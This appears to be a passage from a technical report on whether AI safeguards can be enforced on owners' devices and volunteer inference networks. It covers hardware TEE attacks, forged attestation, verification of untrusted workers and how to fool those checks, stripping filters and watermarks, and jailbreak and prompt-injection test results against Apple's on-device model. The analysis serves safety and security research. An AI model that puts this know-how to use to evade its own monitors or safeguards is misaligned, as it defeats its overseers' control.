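TZ-LLM, like many designs of its kind, assumes that nobody attacks the hardware physically. Chip companies make the same assumption about the much larger TEEs in their server processors. They sell these mainly to cloud customers who want to hide their data from the server operator, not to AI providers who want to restrict what a PC's owner can do.

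### Physical attacks on server processors

Servers mostly use one of three TEEs. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reported breaking all three with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier research had put the cost at around $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs had often dismissed such attacks as impractical outside a laboratory.

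The researchers had physical access to the machines and control of their operating systems, as an owner would. They extracted the secret keys used for attestation from servers with fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors, even though the servers still counted as fully up to date and trusted. Anyone with such a key can sign a false statement about which code is running. The researchers also extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, the Intel attack takes about 15 minutes.

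The attack also undermined Nvidia's protection for AI workloads on GPUs, which relies on the main processor's TEE. Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation with a statement from a different computer, then ran the workloads without TEE protection. One program they tested was a chat interface for a language model. A dishonest worker could likewise send customers valid evidence of a protected model and filter while running something else.

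Researchers extracted a key from a machine in Secret Network, a blockchain system for private transactions. Its validators, the computers that confirm transactions, all shared one master key, so breaking into a single machine exposed the whole network's secrets. A provider that shipped the same encrypted model to every phone would face a similar risk.

Researchers published at least four attacks of this kind within a year. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of computer memory.

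| Attack | Published | Memory | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Forged SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | About $50 | Access to protected data on Intel; hidden changes to virtual machines on AMD |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX attestations; keys from an AMD virtual machine |
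| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Access to protected data and forged attestations on TDX; interference with AMD virtual machines |

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that made a virtual machine under the attacker's control report the measurement of a different, approved one. An owner who had removed a filter could use such a report to hide the change. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), it was also the first attack of its type to alter data in an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read it.

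These attacks may leave no evidence for a remote server to find. KU Leuven (2025), where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, warned that someone with physical access could carry out that attack without leaving a trace. In one DDRop experiment, researchers copied a virtual machine's secrets and then restored its original data. The machine kept running, and its attestation status didn't change.

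Owners can sometimes defeat these protections with software alone. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes such an attack on SEV-SNP by someone who controls the server's hypervisor. The attacker could read and change protected memory, or forge valid attestations. Unlike the physical attacks, this is one that SEV-SNP is supposed to prevent. Manufacturers can often fix software flaws with an update, and a provider can refuse machines without it, as long as owners can't make an outdated machine appear updated.

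A genuine attestation can also come from a different machine than the one that receives the user's data. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted internet connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting data to a compromised machine after the client had verified a legitimate one. The attested router designed by Xie and colleagues also ties its attestation to the connection, so designs like theirs need testing against this attack.

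### What the manufacturers promise

The manufacturers don't dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning that Intel doesn't claim its products stop them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. Arm also said such attacks were out of scope when researchers disclosed Battering RAM, according to The Hacker News (2025).

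This is fairly reasonable for a large data centre. The Ritual developer's essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's sites, and argues that an attacker would struggle to bring in equipment unnoticed. A home PC has none of these protections. A provider that uses one of these TEEs to restrict the PC's owner is relying on a guarantee that the manufacturer never gave.

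An update can't easily solve the problem either. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it couldn't change the memory encryption by updating the microcode, the processor's low-level instructions. The weakness comes from Intel's decision to protect more memory on servers. SGX on PCs supported up to 512 MB, with checks for altered data and for old data presented as new. To support 1 TB, Intel adopted simpler encryption without these checks. Safeguarding a language model against the hardware's owner requires both the larger memory and the stronger protection.

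Intel (2026) describes an optional mode on some server processors that restores part of this protection. The processor stores a short code with each small block of memory to detect changes. The codes take up space that would otherwise help correct memory errors. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode would limit tampering with other people's virtual machines, but attackers could still forge the attestation of their own. The owner of a PC with an altered model would likewise be trying to forge the attestation of their own system.

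Other responses focus on where the processor is. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun checking whether a machine is in a secure cloud, or accepting only particular processors in places they trust. Intel has also designed a Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets a data-centre operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. The Ritual developer considers this the most important development for such networks, although Intel hadn't released the tools when the developer's essay appeared. Such a statement would be useful to a cloud customer, but for a home PC, an honest one would name the person the provider wants to keep out.

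Companies can design chips to resist attacks by whoever possesses them. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. But these chips are made for security-critical systems and wouldn't replace the processor in an ordinary PC.

Strong physical protection also has drawbacks. Oesch and colleagues cite neural-network hardware that splits every sensitive value into random parts, so that no single measurement reveals it. This required about five times as much chip area and time combined. Some chips instead erase their keys when they detect tampering. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately trigger this defence to disable a satellite or heart monitor, and a false alarm on a phone could lock out an honest owner.

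### Few consumer devices have room for a model

Intel's SGX, introduced in 2015, was once the obvious candidate for protected hardware on PCs. Film companies used it much as an AI provider might, to restrict what the computer's owner could do. Software for playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs relied on SGX to protect the films from copying. Intel dropped SGX from its consumer Core processors starting with the 11th generation, so PCs with these newer processors couldn't play the discs.

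Intel probably dropped SGX from PCs mainly because of weak demand, though a long series of published attacks likely contributed. Programmers had to divide each application into protected and unprotected parts, early versions had only 128 MB of protected memory, and SGX had few uses on PCs beyond copy protection. Intel now plans to end SGX on servers as well, after its upcoming Diamond Rapids processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Existing systems will get support into the early 2030s, but Intel is putting its effort into TDX, which it lists for Xeon server processors.

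AMD's SEV-SNP is likewise a feature of its EPYC server processors. Some of its Ryzen processors for PCs can encrypt all of the computer's memory, which helps if someone steals the computer. But this doesn't hide a program from the operating system, because the processor automatically decrypts whatever the system reads. Other software couldn't rely on even this more modest feature. Roach (2026), in *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs*, reports that AMD quietly removed it from some consumer models through a firmware update. After customers complained, AMD promised to restore it in July 2026.

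Nvidia's protected mode is for data-centre GPUs such as the H100, and ordinary gaming cards have no equivalent. A PC owner with a powerful graphics card can run a large model quickly, but the provider can't protect the model on that card in the same way.

Protected hardware is more common on phones but has less room for a model. An iPhone's Secure Enclave is a separate processor for keys and biometric data, and app developers can't load their own models into it. TrustZone on Android phones usually has far too little memory for a language model, and TZ-LLM, which runs language models in TrustZone, is only a research prototype. Some newer Android phones can also run protected virtual machines, whose memory the main operating system can't read. These virtual machines could in principle hold a small model, so phones that support them are probably the best prospect among current consumer devices.

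Smaller TEEs have failed too. Oesch and colleagues cite two attacks that used the processors' own power controls, CLKSCREW on TrustZone and Plundervolt on SGX. Both targeted particular older designs, so they don't show that every phone is vulnerable.

In March 2026, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies said he had extracted a major SGX key from an Intel Gemini Lake chip, a type used in cheap laptops and small PCs. Intel (2026) responded that the researcher had physical access to the machines he tested, that they were running without the latest updates or the recommended settings, and that the work built on flaws it had already addressed, some dating back to 2017. This response is less reassuring for a provider than for someone who keeps a laptop updated, because an owner who wants to defeat a safeguard can keep an old machine for that purpose.

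### How phones and PCs report changes

A device without a protected area large enough for a model can still report whether its software has changed. Android's key attestation works like attestation for a TEE, except that the signed statement describes the phone's operating system. The phone's secure hardware creates a key and a certificate for it, and a chain of signatures links the certificate to Google. The certificate records whether the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, is locked. It also records which key verified the operating system and the date of its security updates.

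If an owner unlocks the bootloader to install different software, the certificate shows that it is unlocked. Some phones let the owner install another operating system and lock the bootloader again. The certificate then shows a locked bootloader and an operating system signed by someone other than the manufacturer.

Many app developers use Google's Play Integrity service, which turns such evidence into simpler verdicts. Its device verdicts have three levels, called basic, device and strong. On recent Android versions, the strong level requires hardware-backed evidence and a security update from the past year. The service can also report whether the app matches the version on Google Play, so a server could detect that a device's owner had removed the app's filter.

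On iPhones, Apple's App Attest creates a key in the Secure Enclave, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app on a genuine Apple device. The app signs its requests to the developer's server with this key. Apple warns developers that App Attest can't reliably identify a phone with a compromised operating system, and recommends using it as one part of a wider risk assessment. App Attest therefore gives a server less information about the operating system than Android's certificate does.

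Neither company's service measures a language model directly, so any assurance about the model depends on both the app and the operating system. A genuine app can check its model file before loading it, and a genuine operating system should stop other programs from altering the app.

Most recent PCs have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component that records how the machine started. Each stage of the start-up process measures the next one, and the TPM combines the new measurement *m* with the value it already holds:

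*R*_new = Hash(*R*_old, *m*).

Software can add to the TPM's record of the boot process but can't set it to a chosen value, so a changed bootloader produces a different result. The TPM can sign the result for a remote server, but the server has to know which results are acceptable, and PCs come with many combinations of firmware and operating system. The industry never built a large-scale system for distributing and updating the acceptable results.

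### Fuses and leaked keys

Most of these reports describe the device's current state, so an owner could install an unapproved operating system, use it for a month, and restore the original software before contacting the server. Samsung's Knox security system addresses this with an electronic fuse. If the phone loads unapproved start-up software, it permanently changes the fuse, and reinstalling Samsung's software doesn't reset it. The phone then loses access to some Knox features, including Samsung's payment service.

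The fuse is good evidence of one kind of tampering. It doesn't record an exploit used while approved software is running, or an attack on the memory from outside. It also doesn't show whether the owner wanted to remove a safeguard or install a newer version of Android on an old phone.

How well the signals work depends partly on how developers use them. In 2021, Muhammad Ibrahim, Abdullah Imran and Antonio Bianchi published a large study of Android apps that used SafetyNet, which Google has since replaced with Play Integrity. More than half of the apps they analysed checked the result on the phone itself, where an owner could change the check, and none used the service entirely correctly. The study is old, but a newer service doesn't help if the developer makes the same mistake.

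People have also extracted attestation keys from Android phones and shared them online, which lets a modified phone pass as an unmodified one. Google publishes a list of revoked certificates so that servers can reject the leaked keys it knows about. As with Nikon's cameras, this works only if the server checks the list, and the list can't include a leaked key that nobody has reported.

Revocation can also hurt honest owners. Android's rules led manufacturers to put the same attestation key on batches of typically 100,000 or more phones, so that apps couldn't use the key to track people. Revoking one leaked key could make every phone in the batch fail attestation. Newer Android phones get short-lived certificates over the internet, which limits the damage from a single leak and makes revocation much easier to justify.

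Slow responses to security flaws give attackers time on PCs and servers too. In 2022, researchers found that SGX machines with known flaws were still treated as trusted months after the flaws became public. Withdrawing trust sooner would have cut off honest customers who were waiting for an update from their computer's manufacturer.

### A device that never calls the server

Attestation gives a provider power over a device only when the device needs something from the provider. If a phone sends its hardest requests to a server, the server can require a fresh attestation each time and refuse a phone that reports an unlocked bootloader. Losing access to the server matters if its model is much better than the one on the phone. The provider could also withhold new models or updates.

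An owner who already has a working model can disconnect the device. The secure hardware might still record any changes the owner makes, but nobody outside would see the record. A provider could design its model to stop working unless it regularly receives a new key, though this would prevent offline use. The key requirement wouldn't help if the owner had already copied the decrypted weights, or if the weights were already public.

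The check is therefore most useful against people who want to keep using the provider's service. It also means more work for people who would otherwise just install a modified app. It does little against someone who wants a private model and doesn't plan to connect again.

### Owners who run their own operating system

Refusing modified devices affects many people who don't want to remove an AI safeguard. Some owners replace the manufacturer's software to keep an old phone secure, protect their privacy or make the phone easier to use. The developers of GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for security and privacy, object that Play Integrity's stricter levels reject their system while accepting phones with much older security updates. They want app developers to use Android's key attestation directly and accept GrapheneOS's public keys.

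Google leaves the decision to app developers. It suggests responding in tiers, so an app could switch off only its riskiest features on a phone that fails a stricter check. For certification, Google also requires manufacturers to pass compatibility tests, which gives developers some assurance about how a phone will behave. Apple doesn't let owners install another operating system on an iPhone, and defends its control of the software as protection against malware.

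The GrapheneOS proposal deals with much of the objection. A locked phone running a known alternative operating system can provide evidence as strong as a phone running the manufacturer's software, so a provider has little security reason to treat it worse. But someone still has to decide which systems to accept, and small projects may never be considered.

Attestation also doesn't help owners who want to change the system themselves. If they can run any code with full control of the phone, they can alter the app and its filter, and an honest attestation can't assure the provider that they haven't. A provider that insists on the filter has to exclude these owners, including the great majority who would never misuse the service. Whether that is justified depends on how dangerous the service would be without the filter. Excluding them is easier to justify for a model that can write working exploits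 than for one that summarises email.

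## Studies of models split across several people's machines

A provider can refuse to serve a phone that fails attestation, but people who pool their own computers to run an open-weight model don't need a provider to serve them. Pooling lets them use models that none of them could run alone. BLOOM, for example, has 176 billion parameters and needs over 350 GB of GPU memory, far more than a home PC has.

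### One request through a volunteer network

Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, describe Petals, a network in which each volunteer's machine holds some of a model's layers. A request works as follows:

1. The user's own program, the client, turns the prompt into lists of numbers. For this it needs less than 3% of BLOOM's weights.
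2. The client picks a chain of machines that together hold all the layers, preferring the fastest chain.
3. Each machine runs its layers, then sends the result to the next machine and a copy to the client. For BLOOM, this is 14,336 numbers per token. If a machine disconnects, the client uses its copies to continue with a replacement.
4. The client turns the last machine's output into a score for every possible token, chooses one, and sends it through the chain to get the next.

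Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM this way on 14 small servers in Europe and North America, some of them personal machines. It produced about 0.8 tokens per second, which is slow for a chatbot, but a single GPU that swaps layers in and out of its memory could produce at most about 0.18.

Only the user's machine needs to handle readable text. The other machines receive numbers, but Borzunov and colleagues warn that machines that run the model's first layers may be able to recover the user's data from those numbers. They advise people with sensitive data to use only machines they trust.

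In the system described in *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the user instead sends the prompt to a coordinator called the scheduler. The scheduler gives the text to the first worker and relays the numbers each worker produces to the next. The last worker picks the next token and returns it to the scheduler, which shows it to the user and starts the next round.

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes the Open Inference Market, in which a gateway sends each job to one worker. The model isn't split, so the worker's GPU runs all of it, and the worker's owner can read the prompt.

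Parallax, from the same company as VeriLLM, is mainly a method for choosing machines. Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) divide the model's layers among GPUs of different speeds, then choose a chain of machines for each request using measurements that the machines update every second or two. They don't specify which machine holds the text. In their tests, Parallax handled up to 3.6 times as many requests per second as an earlier system. They describe the machines as volunteer nodes, but they tested on seven data-centre machines with delays of about 10 milliseconds between them. Home connections would probably be slower and less reliable.

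### Where a safeguard could sit

These papers are about speed and honest computation, so the last two columns of this table are inferences from where each design puts the text.

| Network | Machines with readable text | Who picks the next token | Where a filter or log could sit | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals | User's machine | User's machine | User's machine | The user |
| VeriLLM | Scheduler and first worker; the last worker sees the tokens it picks | Last worker | Scheduler | The scheduler's operator |
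| Open Inference Market | Gateway and worker | Worker | Gateway, or each worker | The gateway's operator, or the worker's owner |

Petals offers the least support for safeguards. A volunteer whose machine runs the first layers could try to reconstruct prompts and refuse harmful ones, but the user's client program would treat a refusal as a failure and look for another machine. The client also picks the tokens, so the user can leave out a watermark that is applied during sampling. A watermark in the weights might last longer if it is spread across the volunteers' layers, but OpenStamp's would not because it is in the final layer, which the client holds.

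Trained refusals remain in the volunteers' weights, where the user can't edit them, but Petals lets users train small additions to the model. These additions stay on the user's machine and leave everyone else's weights unchanged. A user can therefore change how the model behaves for them, even though most of the weights are on other people's computers.

VeriLLM's scheduler and the Open Inference Market's gateway are much better places for a filter, log or account check. Whoever operates them can do most of what a hosted provider does, as long as users can't easily switch to another operator. Lin and Zhang propose to make switching easier by transferring power from the operator to the participants in stages, until several operators accept the same rules and the network can keep running after losing any one of them. A ban by one operator would then matter less, because users could more easily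 go to another.

Joining such a network takes little skill. SwarmLLM, a small open project, connects a new user's computer to its public network the first time the program runs. Block's *Mesh LLM* pools spare GPUs and splits a model automatically if it doesn't fit on one machine.

### Why honest machines disagree

When a network pays its workers, some have a reason to run a smaller or more heavily compressed model than they promised. The obvious way to check is to have someone else repeat the computation.

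Repeating a model's computation to check an answer takes less time than producing the answer. A model writes one token at a time, but a checker who already has the answer can process all its tokens at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that a GPU often processes three to five times as many tokens per second this way. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a training project that used untrusted machines, gives a figure of up to 100 times, but that figure compares the time needed to check a batch of answers with the time needed to write it, rather than tokens per second.

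The checker can't require an identical result, because computers round the numbers they add, and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different GPUs add numbers in different orders, and the same GPU may change the order depending on how many requests it is handling.

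Such differences are tiny, but they can change which token scores highest, and every later token depends on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers when given the same prompt 1,000 times, even though it always chose the highest-scoring token.

Checkers therefore take the worker's text as given, recompute the numbers behind it, and accept small differences. The more types of hardware a network allows, the larger the differences it has to accept, and a worker who cheats will pass the check if their changes stay within that range.

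### Fingerprints of a computation

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that makes a fingerprint from the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, once every 32 tokens. Storing all the intermediate numbers would take too much space, and large values are less sensitive to rounding. The worker stores the values as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes, and the checker recomputes them and compares.

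Computers store these numbers in a form like scientific notation, with an exponent for the rough size and further digits for precision. TOPLOC counts how many of the 128 exponents differ and compares the remaining digits where the exponents match.

| What the worker ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The right model, on various GPUs and software | At most 28 |
| *Limit for passing the check* | *38* |
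| The right model with hidden instructions added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

The check classified every case in these experiments correctly, but the cases were easy to tell apart. Ong and colleagues found a much smaller gap when a worker used 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. They also expect slight fine-tuning and minor prompt changes to be significantly harder to detect. That is a concern for safeguards because a little training can be enough to weaken a model's refusals, and the experiments didn't include a model altered in this way.

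A fingerprint also doesn't prove the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a worker can get the text from anywhere, run it through the right model afterwards, and submit a perfect fingerprint. The requester might then receive an answer that came from a cheaper model or contains an advertisement.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, closes much of this gap by checking how the worker chose each token. The worker and checker agree in advance on a seed, a starting value that makes both generate the same "random" numbers. For each candidate token *i*, the sampling program adds a random number *g*ᵢ, multiplied by the temperature *T* (a setting for how varied the text should be), to the model's score *ℓ*ᵢ. It then picks the token with the highest total. If the worker claims token *c* and the checker gets token *b*, the discrepancy is

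*δ* = (*ℓ*_b + *T* · *g*_b) − (*ℓ*_c + *T* · *g*_c).

This is zero when they agree and small when rounding decides a near tie. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the method reliably detected 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. But when honest workers could use either of two types of GPU, it did not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the agreed 1.0 on one of the models, because differences between the GPUs hid the change.

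In principle, a network could use this kind of check to enforce a watermark, by making the watermark part of the agreed sampling method. A worker who skipped it would pick the wrong tokens. But the people running the network would have to want the watermark, and the workers would need the information used to produce it.

### Commitments and random audits

Checkers can cheat too. If most workers are honest, a lazy checker can approve everything without computing anything and will usually be right. VeriLLM makes checkers prove that they did the work:

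1. For each part of the model, the scheduler randomly assigns one worker and several checkers, using a method that lets others verify the choice.
2. The worker publishes a cryptographic hash of its results, which commits it to them without revealing them.
3. The checkers recompute that part of the model and commit to their own results in the same way.
4. Once everyone has committed, the system picks random positions in the results. The checkers must reveal their values there, with proof that the values match their commitments.
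5. A program on a blockchain compares the revealed values, within a tolerance, and pays or penalises the participants.

If a fraction *α* of someone's values are wrong, checking *n* random positions will miss all the wrong values with probability (1 − *α*)^*n*. If a tenth of the values are wrong, checking 44 positions leaves less than a 1% chance of missing them all.

Wang and colleagues estimate that verification takes about 1% of the resources needed to produce the answer. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, they measured it at 0.78% of inference time, although the verification steps took up 3.5% of the full 1.37-second request. Either figure is low enough for practical use. But they tested the tolerance on only one model, where it distinguished the full-precision version from a compressed one. The design also assumes that most checkers in the whole network are honest.

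### Checking a server's arithmetic on a laptop

The checks so far need someone with enough computing power to run the model or a part of it. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) lets an ordinary laptop check the work of a powerful, untrusted server. The model's weights are public. The server multiplies tables of weights by lists of numbers, which is most of the computation, and the laptop checks the results and does the lighter steps in between.

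Suppose the server says that *y* is the product of the table *M* and the list *x*. Checking a few randomly chosen entries of *y* would probably miss a single wrong one. Maverick therefore uses an error-correcting code *G*, which spreads any error over many positions. Someone computes *Q* = *G*ᵀ*M* once, before any requests, and anyone can verify it. For each check, the laptop makes a list *e* that is zero except in *t* random positions and tests whether

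(*e*ᵀ*Q*)*x* = *e*ᵀ(*G*ᵀ*y*).

Because *e* is mostly zeros, this takes far less work than computing *Mx*. If *y* is wrong anywhere, the code guarantees errors in at least a fraction *δ* of the encoded positions, and the test passes with probability at most

(1 − *δ*)^*t* + 1/(*q* − 1),

where *q* is the number of values in the number system, about two billion in Maverick. With *δ* = 0.2 and *t* = 100, for example, a wrong answer would pass less than once in a billion attempts.

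Maverick does the multiplications with whole numbers, so there is no rounding and no need for a tolerance. Converting the weights to whole numbers changed a standard measure of the models' text prediction by at most 0.2%. Neither the laptop nor the desktop used in the tests could run Llama 4, a 400-billion-parameter model, on its own. With a fast connection to the server, the laptop received 7 to 15 verified tokens per second from it and the desktop 24 to 33. The main drawback is that the client has to store a lot of precomputed data.

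This is much faster than a general cryptographic proof. Merbaum and colleagues cite FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that took 58.8 seconds on a data-centre GPU to prove one token from the same model.

In the mode that produced these speeds, the server has access to the prompt and could filter it. Maverick also has a privacy mode that hides the prompt and answer from the server. This mode protects sensitive text, such as a user's medical questions, but leaves the server with no readable text to check for misuse.

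### Making cheating unprofitable

The Open Inference Market holds back each payment for a while, audits a few jobs at random, and takes all the held earnings of any worker it catches cheating. Workers learn which jobs will be audited only after they have delivered the results.

Let *p* be the probability of an audit, *d* the probability that an audit detects cheating, *E* the earnings a worker would forfeit, and *g* the gain from cheating on one job. Cheating doesn't pay on average if

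*p* · *d* · *E* ≥ *g*.

Suppose a worker does 2,000 jobs a day and the network holds payments for seven days, so the worker has 14,000 payments at stake. Lin and Zhang assume that cheating gains at most one payment per job, since the computing it saves should cost less than the job pays. If audits detect 90% of cheating, the network has to audit at least one job in 12,600. With a safety factor of two, it audits one in 6,300, or about 0.32 jobs per day.

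A worker who does ten times as many jobs has ten times as much to lose, so the network can audit a tenth of the share of jobs it would otherwise audit. The number of audits per worker stays at about 0.32 per day. A new worker has little to lose, so the network audits it more often. In the 2,000-job example, it audits a new worker about 21 times before the held earnings reach their full level.

False alarms limit how well this works, because they take an honest worker's earnings too. Let *f* be the probability that an audit wrongly flags an honest job, *ε* the largest share of income that honest workers will accept losing, and *γ* the gain from cheating as a share of the payment. A suitable audit rate exists only if

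*f*/*d* ≤ *ε*/*γ*.

If honest workers accept a 1% loss, *γ* is 1 and *d* is 0.9, then *f* can be at most 0.9% with no safety margin, or about 0.45% with the factor of two. Holding payments for longer doesn't help, because it raises the cost of a false alarm as much as the penalty for cheating. Tolerating larger differences between machines reduces false alarms but also lets more cheating through.

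Lin and Zhang sent 32 requests to BeeNet, an existing network with a similar design. Repeated answers to the same request matched when they should have. All the requests ran on a cluster whose GPUs were all labelled as the same type, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms a network of assorted home PCs would produce.

The calculation also covers only workers who cheat to save computing. At BeeNet's published prices, a worker earns about $0.00006 for a 1,000-token answer. With the safety factor of two, the expected penalty for altering that answer is about $0.0001. Someone who wants to slip faulty code into a company's software could easily gain more than that. An audit also won't detect a worker who returns the right answer but keeps a copy of the prompt. Lin and Zhang acknowledge that workers may profit in other ways, so they would send outside workers only jobs whose requesters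 agree to let strangers read them.

### A faithful answer to a harmful request

All of these checks protect the requester, not the public. Wang and colleagues consider several kinds of attacker, including dishonest workers, lazy checkers, a corrupt scheduler and outsiders who watch the network or attack the blockchain, but they do not consider a user who asks for an exploit. If the agreed model never refuses requests and supplies the exploit, the worker passes the check and gets paid.

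The checks can even work against safeguards. One of the hidden instructions that TOPLOC detected was to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty. Detecting it helps users, who should know if a worker is censoring their answers. But a worker who added an instruction to refuse requests for exploits would also be changing the prompt, and might fail the same check.

Gaia, another network whose workers each run a complete model, looks for workers whose answers differ from the majority's. Yuan, Snewin and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, tested the idea by asking three models 20 factual questions, 25 times each. On average, answers from different models were at least 32 times as far apart as repeated answers from one model. If most workers in a group ran a model without refusals, the method could flag a worker whose model still refused. Yuan and colleagues also argue that these networks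 must let anyone join without permission, partly to reduce censorship.

A network could use the same tools to enforce safeguards. It could require a model that is good at refusing harmful requests, make a filter part of every job, and withhold payment from workers who skip either. This would help against careless or dishonest workers, but it wouldn't stop users from moving to a network with different rules or running an open-weight model themselves if they have the hardware.

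Borzunov and colleagues expect no direct harm from Petals because people can already get the models it runs in other ways. This is a reasonable argument for BLOOM, which a user could run on one GPU, though much more slowly than with Petals. The argument would be weaker for a much more dangerous model that few people had the hardware to run at a useful speed.

### Keeping part of the model on the provider's server

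A provider could split a model between its own server and users' devices, and never publish the server's part. The device might run the early layers and the server the rest. The provider could then cut off an account, since the device can't finish an answer alone. If the server also picked the tokens, the provider could add a watermark and filter the answer. If the device ran the last layers instead, the user would control both watermarking and filtering.

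Every new token would need a round trip between the device and the server. At 100 milliseconds per round trip, a 200-token answer would take 20 seconds longer, and at 10 milliseconds, two seconds longer. Borzunov and colleagues measured a similar effect in their Petals experiments. When they ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three machines, increasing the network delay from under 5 to 100 milliseconds raised the time per token from about 0.44 to 0.64 seconds.

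The user's device could do more of the computation if the real weights were hidden from it. Merbaum and colleagues describe MOSAIC, a system in which a trusted GPU disguises most of its calculations and passes them to untrusted GPUs. MOSAIC is meant to hide both the model and the user's input from the untrusted GPUs. It doesn't check their results, and the disguise adds some noise to the answers. In the comparison with Maverick, the trusted side took 43 milliseconds per token with a 72-billion-parameter model.

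MOSAIC is for GPUs in the same data centre, which can exchange data many times per token with almost no delay. A provider could in principle act as the trusted side and use the customer's GPU for the heavy computation, but they would have to exchange data over the internet. With a 10-millisecond round trip, even one exchange per layer would add 0.8 seconds to every token for an 80-layer model.

An ordinary split between early and late layers is faster, but it gives the owner real weights to study. It could therefore have the same weakness as designs that protect only some layers in a TEE, especially if the provider has published a similar model whose layers the owner can use to replace the missing ones. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping more of the model on its server, but then it has to do more of the computing.

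## What shipped products and downloaded models show about local safeguards

Apple, Google and Microsoft supply small language models that run entirely on their customers' phones and PCs. Each company also supplies the operating system or browser around its model, so it can make apps use the model through a filter. Someone who downloads an open-weight model chooses the surrounding software and can leave out a filter.

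### Apple's model and its filters

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, includes a language model that runs on the device. In 2025, Apple began letting outside developers use this model, which then had about 3 billion parameters. Their apps send requests through the Foundation Models framework, a part of the operating system. According to Apple (2025), filters in the framework, called guardrails, enforce "a base level of safety" on the model's input and output.

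According to Apple's developer talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), the input filter checks the developer's instructions, the user's prompt and the model's calls to other software. The output filter checks the answer, in case a prompt gets past the input filter. If either filter blocks something, the app gets an error, and the developer has to decide what the app tells the user. Apple compares its layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, where something gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. This approach works well as long as the same trick doesn't defeat several layers at once.

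In 2026, Apple introduced two on-device models. One still has 3 billion parameters. The other has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, so most of it can stay in flash storage until a request needs it. Apple says it trains the models for safety in many languages and uses language-specific guardrail models.

In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) measured the larger model on a MacBook Pro without opening any of its files. A separate safety process holds two models with 300 million parameters each, one that classifies text and one that checks images. Shortly after a long request, this process used 0.7 GiB of memory, about a third of the 2.0 GiB used by all of Apple's models. The system log also contained a reference to a list of tokens that the main model may not output. Apps never access any of these models directly, because a system service passes their requests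 along.

An ordinary app therefore can't skip the filters or change the weights. Protection against the device's owner is only as strong as the operating system's defences, some of which Mac owners can switch off.

Some evidence of what happens once those defences are gone comes from Apple's other models. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) studied the many small models that Apple's systems use for jobs such as sorting text messages and predicting battery use. Most of these model files sit on a sealed part of the disk, and the device verifies the seal when it starts. The researchers found no further check on individual files. On a virtual test device with Apple's restrictions removed, they made a tiny change to one model's weights, which flipped its prediction for seven of eight test inputs. They didn't report the missing check to Apple because an attacker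 needs full control of the device to exploit it, but an owner who wants to remove a safeguard may well have that control.

Owners can also study a local safeguard for as long as they like. *macOS 15.1 Beta 1* (Willison, 2024) describes how a Reddit user found Apple's instructions to its models in readable files on a Mac. One set of instructions appeared to be for a safety filter that labels each image request safe or unsafe. It listed twelve unsafe categories, including violence, drugs and self-harm. Willison expected people to trick this filter easily, but he didn't report a test, and the files came from a beta version. A provider can keep such instructions secret much more easily when the filter runs on its own server.

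### Attacks that use only prompts

The security company CyCraft tested Apple's model in June 2025, on the first beta of macOS 26. CyCraft's *A First Look* (2025) scores it 99.5% for resisting 2,280 ready-made jailbreak prompts, compared with 92.9% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size. Apple's filters blocked most of these prompts before the model produced an answer, so the score mostly reflects the filters. The system did less well against prompt injections, which try to override the developer's instructions, blocking 70.4% of 196 attempts.

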